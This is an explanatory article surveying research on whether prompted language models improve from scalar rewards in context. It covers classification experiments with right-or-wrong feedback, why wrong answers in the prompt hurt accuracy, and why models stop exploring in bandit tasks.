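# In-context reinforcement learning from scalar rewards in prompted language models

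## What does it mean for a prompted model to learn from rewards?

In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) is the improvement of a language model over a series of attempts, without retraining, when the only new information it receives is a record of its earlier answers and their scores. After each attempt, a program adds the answer and its score to the prompt, and the model answers again. Researchers have tested this on tasks ranging from sorting bank customers' queries to competition mathematics. The answers often improve, but researchers disagree about why.

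A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterward, and on the text in its context window. The context window holds all the text the model can refer to while writing a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* likens it to a "working memory". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had a context window of 2,048 tokens. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* gives a limit of up to a million tokens for the company's current flagship models, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Windows of roughly that size make it practical to keep hundreds or thousands of past attempts in a prompt.

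In 2020, prompts usually contained a set of correct examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 worked examples of a task, such as English sentences with their French translations, followed by an unfinished one. The model completed it, often well, with no change to its weights. They called this in-context learning, and noted in a footnote that the term is neutral on whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it met in training. The same doubt applies to the work on rewards.

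In reinforcement learning, an agent in some situation (the state) takes an action and receives a number (the reward). The reward provides less information than a correct example would, because it doesn't identify the right action. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means changing the policy so that rewards increase.

The agent learns only about the options it tries, so it has to choose between exploration (trying an option whose value is uncertain) and exploitation (repeating the option that looks best so far). The multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, is the simplest problem that involves this choice. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with five buttons, where one button gives a reward 60% of the time and the other four each give one 40% of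 the time.

Suppose the agent tries each button once and then always presses the one with the best average. There is a 40% chance that the best button gives no reward on its single trial. If that happens and any other button gives a reward, the agent never returns to the best one, because a button that has given a reward once always has an average above zero. The chance of being permanently stuck after five presses is about 35%. Regret, the usual measure of such losses, is the reward an agent gives up by not taking the best action every time.

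In a contextual bandit, each round brings a new input, and the best action depends on it. The "context" here is the input, not the prompt. Classification with right-or-wrong feedback is a contextual bandit in which regret is the number of mistakes so far.

### The loop

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, set out the procedure for a prompted model formally. One round goes like this:

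1. The model observes an input *x*.
2. It samples an output *y* from π(*y* | *C*, *x*), the probability of each output given the context *C* and the input.
3. A reward function returns a reward *r* for that output.
4. The program stores the triple (*x*, *y*, *r*), which makes up one episode.
5. The program builds the next *C* from the stored episodes, and a new round begins.

The model together with its prompt is the policy π, *x* is the state and *y* is the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, past episodes improve the policy by changing the weights. Here the weights stay constant, and past episodes can improve the policy only by changing the context *C* from round to round. Deleting the context restores the original policy. Step 5 doesn't specify which episodes to keep. The program might keep all of them, only the successes, or a random handful, and this choice matters a great deal.

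In a hypothetical session, a model must assign each bank customer's query one of 77 labels. After each answer, it is told only whether it was right. The number of labels comes from Banking77, a dataset of such queries that Monea and colleagues used.

| Round | Customer's query (*x*) | Model's label (*y*) | Verdict (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I ordered a card last week and it isn't here. | lost or stolen card | wrong |
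| 2 | The machine at the station ate my card. | card swallowed | right |
| 3 | How long does a new card take to reach me? | card arrival | right |
| 4 | Still no sign of the card you posted. | ? | |

In round 4, the model's prompt contains the first three rows, with each verdict written as a short sentence. The model has never been given the correct label for round 1. But it produced the correct label "card arrival" itself in round 3, so the prompt now includes a correct example of that label, and the new query looks rather like it.

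A "right" verdict identifies the correct label, while a "wrong" verdict rules out only one label and leaves 76. A model that never tries "card arrival" therefore never gets an example of it, however many verdicts its prompt contains, so the model has to explore. This need for exploration separates the loop from ordinary in-context learning, where a person has already found the correct answers and written them down.

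### Many inputs once, or one task many times

Experimenters have run the loop in two ways, and a rising score means something different in each.

Monea and colleagues gave the model a stream of 5,000 or 10,000 inputs, depending on the dataset, each seen once. Every 500 steps, they measured its accuracy on 500 test queries that never appeared in the stream. The model has no earlier answers to these queries to repeat, so if its accuracy rises, something in the earlier episodes has helped it with inputs it had not seen.

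In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had the model attempt the same task repeatedly, a method they call ICRL prompting. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four given numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each prompt contains as many earlier attempts as fit, each labelled with the word "Reward" and a number, followed by the task description and an instruction. The instruction is either to try something different or to give the best answer in light of the highest-scoring attempts. In one variant, the model chooses between the two. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) also used repeated attempts, up to 50 at a single programming problem, and the reward was the share of automatic tests passed.

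Scores can rise over repeated attempts for reasons other than learning from rewards. A good answer stays in the prompt, where the model can copy it or edit it slightly. More attempts also raise the chance of at least one success, even without feedback. The obvious comparison is therefore Best-of-N, in which the model makes N independent attempts and the experimenter keeps the best. The running maximum, which is the best score so far, can never fall, so a rise in it is weak evidence of learning. Plotting the score of each attempt is more informative because that score can fall.

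A weakness of the stream is that a model that already understands banking may need to learn little more than what the labels look like and how finely they divide the subject. It can learn both from a few dozen correctly labelled queries.

### What the loop resembles

Reinforcement learning usually changes a model's weights to make rewarded actions more likely. Computing these changes takes a backward pass through the network, which *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes as requiring a lot of memory and computation for large networks. The ICRL loop needs only forward passes, which compute an output from an input. The bigger difference is that a change to the weights, unlike a change to the context, outlasts the conversation and can affect how the model handles unrelated tasks.

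The name of the field comes from a different kind of experiment. Moeini and colleagues trace the idea back to work from 2016 and the term to *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), by Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind. Laskin and colleagues ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many small tasks and saved each agent's whole history, from its first clumsy moves to competence. They then trained a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) from scratch to predict the next action in these histories, with enough of the history in view to cover several episodes. Because the agents keep improving across episodes, the network has to predict behaviour slightly better than what it has just seen to predict the next action accurately.

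Laskin and colleagues then froze the weights and gave the network new tasks, with its own history as context. It improved from episode to episode. In one task, Dark Room, it had to find an invisible goal on a nine-by-nine grid, and only the reward showed when it had arrived. In another, a ten-armed bandit, the odd-numbered arms had been the good ones 95% of the time in training. The test reversed this, and the network handled the change. A second network, trained in the same way but only on records of experts who were no longer improving, did poorly on the bandit. So imitation can produce trial-and-error improvement if the thing imitated is improving.

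This line of work continues, for example in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026), but it does not settle anything about prompted language models. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that studying networks built to explore cannot show whether a general-purpose model, trained in the standard way, will explore when it is only prompted.

The third related method is verbal self-criticism, which is the easiest to confuse with ICRL because it also works through the prompt. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an evaluator scores an attempt, and a language model then reads the attempt and the score and writes advice on what went wrong. The prompt for the next attempt includes that advice. On one set of reasoning questions, adding the written reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points over just showing the model its most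 recent attempt. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) drops the outside score and has one model write a draft, criticise it and revise it. The criticism has to be specific, for example that a program adding up the numbers from 1 to *n* is slow because it loops, and should use the formula *n*(*n*+1)/2.

The content of such criticism matters. When the task was to rewrite a passage to reverse its sentiment, Madaan and colleagues got a score of 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. The method gained almost nothing on mathematics problems, where ChatGPT's feedback on its own work was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. A reward of 3 out of 10 contains no advice, so the model has to work out what to change by comparing attempts, if it does so at all. Kwon and colleagues use the term direct ICRL for the version that gives the model only raw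 attempts and their rewards, with no commentary. This is the version to study for the effect of the reward, since a gain in Reflexion might come from the reward or from the advice.

### Pursuing the reward, or continuing the pattern

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, which does not obviously lead it to try to raise a number that appears in a prompt. Most of the models in these experiments had also been trained to follow instructions, which complicates the question. If the number goes up anyway, one possibility is that the model is in some sense pursuing it, by identifying what the high-scoring answers have in common and producing more of that because it scores well. Song and colleagues lean towards this explanation. They write that the model can "maximize the scalar reward signal" during use, based on what they call a duck test, a list of behaviours that one would expect of a reinforcement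 learning algorithm and that they observe.

The model may instead be continuing a document, since a record of attempts with rising scores most naturally continues with a good attempt. Or a prompt full of answers of the right general kind may draw out more of the same, regardless of their scores. Laskin and colleagues' result makes the first explanation quite credible, because they trained their network only to predict. But the training data contained thousands of histories of improvement, and it is much less clear how often ordinary text contains anything similar. Kwon and colleagues favour the second explanation and treat direct ICRL as a special case of in-context learning. The textbook chapter on the subject in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the hedged phrase "(apparent) reinforcement learning".

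Some of this disagreement is about terminology. The survey by Moeini and colleagues uses "in-context improvement" for the observed rise in performance as relevant material builds up in the context, and "in-context reinforcement learning" for the hypothesis that this rise occurs because the network's forward pass carries out a reinforcement learning algorithm. They define such algorithms broadly enough to include imitation learning, so a model that only imitates the good attempts in its prompt could still count, and both sides could be right.

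The definition does not settle whether the reward makes any difference. This matters in practice because a model that pursues whatever number it is given would also pursue a badly chosen one, whereas a model that copies the attempts in its prompt would go wrong mainly when those attempts are bad. An easy way to distinguish the two is to falsify or delete the scores while leaving the recorded answers unchanged. If the model is using the reward, the improvement should shrink or disappear. If it is continuing a pattern of answers, little should change. Published studies report both results.

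## Do models improve when told only whether they were right?

Models improve by a wide margin when told only whether they were right, provided that the program deletes their wrong answers before the next prompt. The improvement is too large to be due to chance. Monea and colleagues first reported this in October 2024 and presented the final version of their study at COLM, a language modelling conference, in 2025. When they kept the wrong answers in the prompt, labelled as wrong, accuracy hardly rose and often fell. It is less clear why the wrong answers do harm, and whether a model could learn from them under better conditions.

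### The experiment

Monea and colleagues used five datasets of short texts, in which each text has one correct label. Banking77 contains bank customers' queries and has 77 labels. CLINC150 has 150 labels, such as "calendar update", for requests, and NLU has 68 labels, such as "audio volume mute", for commands to a household robot. TREC and TREC-fine contain questions, which the model must sort into 6 broad types, such as "entity", for TREC and 50 narrower ones, such as "entity vehicle", for TREC-fine.

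Most runs used either Meta's Llama 3.1 8B or Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, which have roughly 8 billion and 7 billion weights. Both are instruction-tuned (trained further to follow instructions). In each run, the model labelled 10,000 texts, or 5,000 for the smaller TREC datasets, always in the same order.

The reward has only two values, and a program turns each into a sentence. In one example from the paper, a customer asks about changing a PIN and the model answers "verify top up". The prompt then continues: "The answer 'verify top up' is wrong! You can do better!" A correct answer is followed by similar praise that repeats the label. Because the feedback is in sentences, the result doesn't depend on whether the model can interpret a number.

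Each accuracy test used the history in the prompt at that point in the stream. With 500 test texts, the sampling error is about four points either way. The commands Monea and colleagues published for their main results use a single random seed, so each figure below comes from one run. Differences of a few points therefore mean little.

### The list of labels

The prompt doesn't list the possible labels, and Monea and colleagues present the task as one in which the model has to discover them. But the program that selects the model's words has the list and uses it to limit the output to valid labels, a technique called constrained decoding.

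A language model scores every possible next token and chooses among them according to those scores. *Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models* (2022) introduced a restriction for classification tasks, mainly to save computation, that allows only tokens that could still lead to a valid label at each step. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024), which Monea and colleagues followed, gets the same effect by adding a large constant to the scores of those tokens. If the model would have written "delivery delay" but no label begins with "delivery", the program picks from the permitted first words, perhaps "card", and the output can then only become "card arrival", "card swallowed" or another valid label.

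Every answer is therefore one of the dataset's labels, so the model can't waste attempts on invented names, and every wrong answer in its history contains the name of a real category. An application without a fixed list of answers would have neither advantage. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* tested Llama 2 models with ordinary correct examples and found lower accuracy without the constraint, particularly with many labels, although the general trends were the same.

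I would expect the same here, with lower figures and a similar ranking of methods, since all the methods had the constraint. The constraint also matters later because the model can output only a label, so it cannot reason in writing before it answers.

### Naive and Naive+

The two simplest methods, Naive and Naive+, follow the loop described earlier. They start with an empty store of episodes and copy the whole store into the prompt for each new text. Naive adds every episode to the store, while Naive+ adds only those in which the answer was correct.

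When the prompt is full, both methods drop the oldest episodes. By a cautious estimate in the paper, Llama's 128,000-token window holds 1,673 Banking77 episodes, only a fraction of a 10,000-step run.

The extra line in Naive+ greatly changes the prompt. With Naive, Llama got 8,755 of the 10,000 Banking77 queries wrong, so about seven of every eight episodes in its history were mistakes, and a full prompt contained perhaps 200 correct examples. With Naive+, the model collected 5,642 correct episodes over the run, enough to fill the prompt three times.

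Naive+ also discards each failed attempt, so after a mistake the next prompt differs from the last only in the new text. If the model keeps confusing late cards with stolen ones, the prompt contains nothing to correct it, and only random sampling can produce a different label. Monea and colleagues therefore ran Naive+ at a setting that makes the output more random.

A Naive+ prompt contains correct examples and some praise, so it looks almost exactly like a prompt for ordinary in-context learning. Monea and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance but call it cosmetic, because the model had to find the correct answers itself. That seems right as a description of the whole loop. But the program has already discarded the mistakes, so every verdict in the prompt is "right" and can't help the model tell good answers from bad.

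### How much accuracy rose

The table gives percentage accuracy on the test texts at the start and end of each run. Stochastic ICRL is Monea and colleagues' third method. It also keeps only correct episodes, but shows the model a random selection of them. The last column gives the same model's accuracy when the prompt contains as many correctly labelled examples as fit, which serves as a ceiling.

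| Model and dataset | Naive | Naive+ | Stochastic | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Banking77 | 17.2 → 10.4 | 15.2 → 64.8 | 17.2 → 66.0 | 84.6 |
| Llama, CLINC150 | 24.6 → 29.2 | 9.2 → 83.6 | 24.6 → 81.4 | 94.4 |
| Llama, NLU | 33.8 → 32.2 | 28.6 → 57.8 | 33.8 → 70.6 | 84.4 |
| Llama, TREC | 47.6 → 41.2 | 32.6 → 74.4 | 47.6 → 83.6 | 87.2 |
| Llama, TREC-fine | 23.8 → 29.0 | 7.0 → 61.0 | 23.8 → 74.0 | 76.0 |
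| Qwen, Banking77 | 6.4 → 17.4 | 7.0 → 57.2 | 6.2 → 72.2 | 86.2 |
| Qwen, CLINC150 | 15.4 → 10.8 | 13.8 → 80.2 | 15.4 → 83.8 | 96.0 |
| Qwen, NLU | 21.6 → 23.0 | 24.8 → 78.8 | 20.8 → 74.8 | 87.4 |
| Qwen, TREC | 43.0 → 29.2 | 37.2 → 66.4 | 44.0 → 80.6 | 88.0 |
| Qwen, TREC-fine | 14.6 → 1.4 | 12.2 → 53.6 | 14.4 → 70.4 | 81.2 |

Naive lost accuracy in six of the ten runs, and its best gain was 11 points. Naive+ and Stochastic ICRL improved accuracy in every run. In the most quoted result, Qwen's accuracy on Banking77 queries it had never seen rose from 6.2% to 72.2% after it was told only whether its own guesses were right.

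Monea and colleagues report that Naive+ and Stochastic ICRL improve on zero-shot accuracy (accuracy with no episodes in the prompt) by 28.6 to 74.4 points for Llama and 29.2 to 68.4 for Qwen. In the appendix figures, which the table reproduces, Llama's smallest gain is 29.2 points, not 28.6. The 74.4 also somewhat overstates the improvement. It is the Naive+ gain on CLINC150, measured from a starting accuracy of 9.2%, which is so low partly because the extra randomness produces more bad guesses. At the ordinary setting, Llama starts at 24.6%, which makes the gain 59 points. Measured from the better of the two starting points, the gains are still very large, at 24 to 59 points for Llama and 22 to 68 for Qwen.

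The gap between the methods and the ceiling varies. With Stochastic ICRL, Llama ended within 2 points of the ceiling on TREC-fine and nearly 19 points below it on Banking77. Part of the shortfall is probably because the model seldom or never produced some labels, so its prompt had few or no examples of them. Accuracy on the datasets with many labels was also still rising when the runs ended, so a longer stream might have narrowed the gap.

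### Larger models

Monea and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The figures again show accuracy at the start and end of the run.

| Qwen2.5 size | Banking77, Naive+ | Banking77, Stochastic | CLINC150, Stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 8.2 → 28.4 | 14.6 → 36.4 | 11.8 → 55.2 |
| 1.5B | 7.4 → 25.8 | 9.2 → 52.4 | 18.2 → 68.4 |
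| 3B | 8.2 → 53.2 | 9.4 → 61.4 | 14.8 → 81.2 |
| 7B | 7.0 → 57.2 | 6.2 → 72.2 | 15.4 → 83.8 |
| 14B | 12.6 → 50.6 | 14.4 → 73.0 | 24.8 → 88.2 |
| 32B | 13.2 → 51.8 | 14.4 → 77.8 | 28.0 → 88.4 |
| 72B | 18.6 → 59.2 | 21.2 → 79.4 | 36.0 → 90.6 |

Even the smallest model more than doubled its accuracy, and larger models generally finished higher. But with Stochastic ICRL, the 7B model gained the most on these two datasets. On CLINC150, the 72B model finished higher than the 7B model but gained less (55 points against 68), because it started with more than twice the accuracy and had less room to improve. With Naive+, increasing model size beyond 3B made little consistent difference on Banking77.

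Larger models may do better in the table because they make better use of correct examples from any source, rather than because they are better at learning from rewards in particular. The supervised ceiling would help separate these explanations, but Monea and colleagues report it for only the 7B model in this family.

Even the 72B model, a hundred times the size of the smallest one, did not improve steadily with Naive, which keeps the model's mistakes in the prompt. Monea and colleagues measured steady progress by the rank correlation between accuracy and the number of steps, which is 1 if accuracy always rises and −1 if it always falls. For the 72B model with Naive, the correlation was −0.46 on Banking77, −0.63 on NLU and 0.16 on CLINC150. With Stochastic ICRL, it was 0.97, 0.91 and 0.99.

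### Why wrong answers do harm

The main comparison between Naive and Naive+ is flawed because the two methods also used different amounts of randomness. Monea and colleagues addressed this with further Llama runs that differed only in which episodes the program kept. They did the same for Stochastic ICRL, where each stored episode has a one-in-ten chance of entering a given prompt.

| Episodes kept | Banking77, full history | Banking77, random tenth | CLINC150, full history | CLINC150, random tenth |
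|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 15.2 → 64.8 | 17.2 → 66.0 | 9.2 → 83.6 | 24.6 → 81.4 |
| Correct and wrong | 15.6 → 18.4 | 17.2 → 45.8 | 9.2 → 17.0 | 24.6 → 58.2 |
| Wrong only | 15.2 → 6.0 | 17.2 → 21.4 | 9.2 → 8.2 | 24.6 → 20.8 |

Once the history is full, every wrong episode in it displaces a correct one, which may be one reason that including mistakes lowers scores. This can't explain the results for the random tenth, which never filled the window. It also seems unlikely to explain the 20-point drop on Banking77, where including mistakes removed only about a quarter of the correct examples. By the end of the run with mistakes, a typical prompt had about 400 correct examples and 600 wrong ones, compared with 540 correct examples in the run without mistakes.

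The small amount of information in a wrong verdict may partly explain why Naive does poorly, but it isn't the whole problem. If all 77 labels are equally likely, finding the right one provides log₂ 77, or about 6.3 bits, of information, while ruling one out provides log₂(77/76), or about 0.02 bits, roughly a three-hundredth as much. With the 6 labels of TREC, the figures are 2.6 and 0.26 bits, so a mistake provides a tenth as much information as a success, and Naive should have done reasonably well. Instead, Llama fell from 47.6% to 41.2% and Qwen from 43.0% to 29.2%. Each model had produced more than 1,000 correct answers during the run and would have done better by ignoring its mistakes.

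The remaining explanation is that the model imitates the answers in its prompt, including those labeled wrong. Kwon and colleagues found a similar effect in programming tasks. They put ten earlier attempts at a problem in the prompt of Qwen-3.5-9B, without scores, and sampled 500 new programs. The share that matched one of the ten rose from 16.3% to 34.3%. The share that matched the lowest-reward attempt rose from 0.7% to 3.1%, and adding the true rewards lowered it only to 2.5%. If labels behave the same way, they would do little to stop the model from copying the many wrong answers in a Naive prompt.

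### Studies in which mistakes helped

Monea and colleagues conclude that language models have trouble learning from mistakes implicitly, that is, without explicit reasoning about them. The title of *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict this directly. In that study, seven models were given eight worked examples from mathematics, each with a wrong solution followed by a correct one. One example asks for the calories in a box of four bags, with 20 cookies to a bag and 20 calories to a cookie. The wrong solution divides by the number of bags and gets 100, and the correct one multiplies and gets 1,600. The prompt doesn't explain the error.

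The prompt with both correct and incorrect solutions beat one with only correct solutions in 85% of the combinations of model, dataset and task, and beat one that explained each error in 88%. To test whether the gain over the correct-only prompt came from length, Alazraki and colleagues extended that prompt from eight examples to fourteen. The prompt with mistakes still did better more than 80% of the time.

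These percentages count every win, however small. Some of the tasks also ask the model to judge or repair a given solution, where having seen wrong solutions is an obvious advantage. On new problems, which are closer to ICRL, the average gain over the correct-only prompt was 1.6 points. The prompt with mistakes did better in 22 of the 28 combinations, but Cohere's Command R model did worse with it on three of the four datasets. So the effect is real but modest, and much smaller than the gap between Naive and Naive+.

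Zhang, Madaan and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes*, had the model put its lessons into words. Their method, LEAP, starts from a few questions with known answers:

1. The model answers each question 15 times, with some randomness, and the program picks out the wrong answers.
2. The model reads each wrong answer beside the correct one and explains what went wrong.
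3. In one version, the model condenses these explanations into about five general principles.
4. The program adds the explanations or principles to a normal prompt of correct examples, and the model answers new questions.

GPT-4's accuracy rose from 72.1% to 79.6% on DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, and from 36.4% to 39.7% on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. It gained a point or less on two mathematics tests. Gemini Pro got worse on HotpotQA, apparently because the principles it wrote were too specific to the examples they came from. In preliminary tests, open-source models wrote useful principles but failed to follow them, and did not improve.

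The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they gave the models different things:

| | Naive ICRL | Alazraki and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer beside the mistake | no | yes | yes, while writing the lessons |
| Mistakes in the final prompt | up to thousands | eight | none, only lessons |
| Form of the answer | a label | worked steps | worked steps |
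| Reasoning before the answer | impossible | yes | yes |

The correct answer probably matters most. A wrong solution beside a correct one shows exactly where the two differ, whereas "verify top up is wrong" does not identify the right label. "Implicit" also has two meanings here. For Alazraki and colleagues, it means that the prompt contains no explanation of the error, but their models still wrote out their reasoning when they answered. In the experiment of Monea and colleagues, constrained decoding prevented this. Neither study shows that a model can learn from its own mistakes when told only that they were mistakes.

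### Reasoning models

Monea and colleagues suggested that explicit reasoning might be what was missing. This is easier to test with reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, and included one or two failed solutions to each problem in the prompt. They instructed the models to check each solution before writing a new one.

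Accuracy usually fell when models were shown a failed solution, typically by 10 to 20 points. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B went from 51.9% with no earlier solution to 17.5% with one failed solution. The strongest models lost much less. GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1% on the 2024 problems and from 87.5% to 81.7% on those from 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8% on the 2024 problems. None of these three models scored higher with the failed solution, so the results don't show that they learned from it. The two sets contain only 10 and 13 problems, with 16 answers to each, so small changes mean little.

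Cheng and colleagues then told the models that the earlier solution was wrong and warned them not to copy it. Accuracy still dropped substantially on most tasks. In the Game of 24, they also measured how similar two answers were by writing each as a tree of arithmetic operations and counting the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Answers written after seeing the failed one were more similar to it than answers written without it. The models were reusing parts of the failed approach even when they didn't repeat the answer.

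The best evidence for Monea and colleagues' suggestion comes from cases where a model itself correctly judged the earlier solution to be wrong. In those cases, Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron models partly recovered, and sometimes did better than with no earlier solution, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal accuracy. Cheng and colleagues point out that selecting these cases favours occasions when the model was reasoning well anyway, so the Nemotron result is only suggestive.

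*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. It tested models on tasks with many steps and found that accuracy at each step fell sharply as the share of errors in the history grew, except in recent reasoning models. The two results are compatible if models can set aside an error in an earlier step more easily than a complete but wrong solution to the current problem, though neither study tests this.

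Other work suggests that models struggle to recover from a mistake even when the verdict is accurate. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a program told a model that its answers were wrong, even when they were right. The model fixed only about 6% of its wrong answers. It also abandoned 22–32% of its correct ones, but that is a reasonable response to a false verdict. Fuller feedback doesn't solve the problem either. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models made limited use of a teacher's comments over several turns on hard reasoning tasks.

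The reward itself can include a request for reasoning. *TR-ICRL* (2026), a method for medical and mathematical questions, tells the model to review a wrong answer and "Find the reason for the mistake." But none of these studies repeats Monea and colleagues' test on a stream of new texts with a model that can reason before choosing a label. The newest models in these studies date from 2025.

So far, removing the mistakes from failed solutions has worked better than explaining them. When Cheng and colleagues had the models filter failed solutions down to the useful steps, the models regained much of their lost accuracy, and in some cases all of it. They also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it found an error. This raised its accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it reached when given no earlier solution. The training also made it worse at using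 correct earlier solutions.

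## Why do models stop trying new answers?

Models stop trying new answers mainly because they tend to repeat answers already in the prompt and to choose whichever option has the best record so far, even when they have barely tried the others. In the ICRL loop, both tendencies reinforce themselves, because each choice can become part of the next prompt. The model may then settle early on a few outputs and never find out whether others are better, which is called exploration collapse. Most of the evidence comes from multi-armed bandits, where an experimenter can see exactly which options a model has tried.

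### How an early success crowds out other answers

Suppose the bank's program uses Naive+, which keeps only correct answers, and the model's first few correct answers are all "lost or stolen card". Every example in the next prompt then has that label. When a customer asks about a card that hasn't arrived, the model answers "lost or stolen card", the only label in its examples. The answer is wrong, so the program discards it. When another customer really has lost a card, the same answer is right, so the program adds it to the examples. After a hundred rounds, the prompt might have dozens of examples of "lost or stolen card" and none of "card arrival".

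The filter ensures that the stored answers are correct, but not that they are varied. The model is less likely to try a new label when other labels fill the prompt. To break this loop, the model has to guess a missing label by chance or receive a query so close to the label's name that the examples don't matter.

Monea and colleagues saw an extreme case of this with Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. To save computation, they tried a version of the loop that keeps eight separate prompts and picks one at random for each new query. If the answer is correct, the loop adds it to each prompt with a fixed probability. One of Phi's prompts became so biased towards a single label that the model gave only that label whenever that prompt was used. The bias then spread to the other prompts, and accuracy collapsed. Accuracy recovered later in the Banking77 run, although Monea and colleagues thought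 such recoveries unlikely. Phi learned normally with more than 32 prompts, while Llama 3.1 8B needed only eight, so some models are much more prone to collapse than others.

### The simplest case

An agent can also get stuck without any tendency to copy, like the earlier one that always pressed the button with the best average. Suppose there are two options, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and one that does so with probability 0.4, and that both otherwise give 0. The agent tries each option once, which can produce four different pairs of results. It then always chooses the option with the best average so far, tossing a coin if the averages are equal.

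| Better option's first result | Worse option's first result | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | The agent stays with the better option |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | The agent stays with the worse option |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | The agent stays with whichever option pays first |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | The agent may switch several times and can end up with either |

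In the second row, the agent never returns to the better option, whose average stays at 0. The third row adds 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096 to the probability of getting stuck, because the worse option is the first to give a reward 40% of the time. The agent therefore gets stuck on the worse option in at least a quarter of runs, and then receives an average of 0.2 less reward per round than the better option would give. A longer run doesn't help, because all the new evidence is about the worse option.

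Bandit algorithms avoid the trap by giving an option credit for being uncertain. The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), the usual yardstick in this research, chooses the option with the highest value of

average reward + α√(log *t* / *N*)

where *t* is the number of rounds so far, *N* is the number of times the agent has chosen that option, and α sets how much it explores. Take the unlucky case in the second row, with α = 1. Say that ten rounds have passed, one on the better option and nine on the worse, which has paid four times. The worse option's value is 0.44 + 0.51 = 0.95, and the better option's is 0 + 1.52 = 1.52, so UCB goes back to the better one. An option's bonus keeps growing for as long as the agent neglects it, so UCB never abandons an option for good.

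### GPT-4 and the five buttons

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested whether language models explore in this way without special training. Their main test was 100 rounds of the five-button bandit described earlier, with a gap of 0.2 between the best button and the rest. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, all from 2023.

They varied the prompt in five ways. The story was about either buttons or advertisements. The instructions either included a hint about the need to balance exploration and exploitation or omitted it. The history was either a raw list of rounds or a summary giving the number of tries and the average reward for each button. The model had to name either one button or a probability for each. It either reasoned step by step before answering or answered directly. Combining these options gives 32 prompts, and they also varied the randomness of the output.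 GPT-4 was expensive, so they tested it on ten representative set-ups, with ten runs of each.

Total reward is a poor measure at this scale because it depends too much on luck. GPT-4 with the most basic prompt had a higher median reward than the one set-up that worked, because some of its runs happened to settle on the best button at once. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted suffix failures, which are runs where the model never chooses the best button after a certain round. The table uses the halfway point.

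| Chooser | Runs | Runs that abandoned the best button | Rounds spent on a button with the best average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1,000 | 2% | 76% |
| Greedy rule (always take the best average) | 1,000 | 48% | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 10 | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with summary | 10 | 60% | 99% |
| GPT-4 with hint, summary and request to reason | 10 | 30% | 93% |
| The same, with the request to reason repeated | 10 | 0% | 69% |

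Of all the set-ups tried with any model, only the one in the last row succeeded. The repeated request mattered because GPT-4 often did not follow the first one. In two other set-ups, GPT-4 also never stopped choosing the best button, but it gave a probability for each button and kept spreading its choices almost evenly, so it made little use of what it had found.

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best button about as often as the greedy rule does, but it chose a button with the best average in only about half of the rounds, so greed alone can't explain its choices. In individual runs, it stayed with one button for long stretches, which looks more like repetition. When a summary replaced the raw list, GPT-4 had no long series of identical choices to copy. It still got stuck, but its choices were now almost perfectly greedy.

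A longer test, with 40 runs of 200 rounds, compared the successful set-up with the same set-up using the raw history instead of the summary. GPT-4 abandoned the best button in one run (3%) with the summary and five runs (12%) without it. If the two prompts were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five. The evidence that GPT-4 needed the summary is therefore weaker than it first seems, although the raw-history version also did worse than UCB.

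Problem difficulty also matters. With four buttons and a gap of 0.5, most GPT-4 set-ups avoided suffix failures and earned large rewards. They did so mostly by being greedy, which usually works when one option is obviously better.

### Doing the arithmetic for the model

With a summary, the model doesn't have to work out averages from a long list. *EVOLVE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) went further and used a program to calculate both parts of the UCB formula, the average and the bonus, for every option. The prompt included these numbers and a description of the algorithm, so the model only had to add two numbers for each option and choose the largest total.

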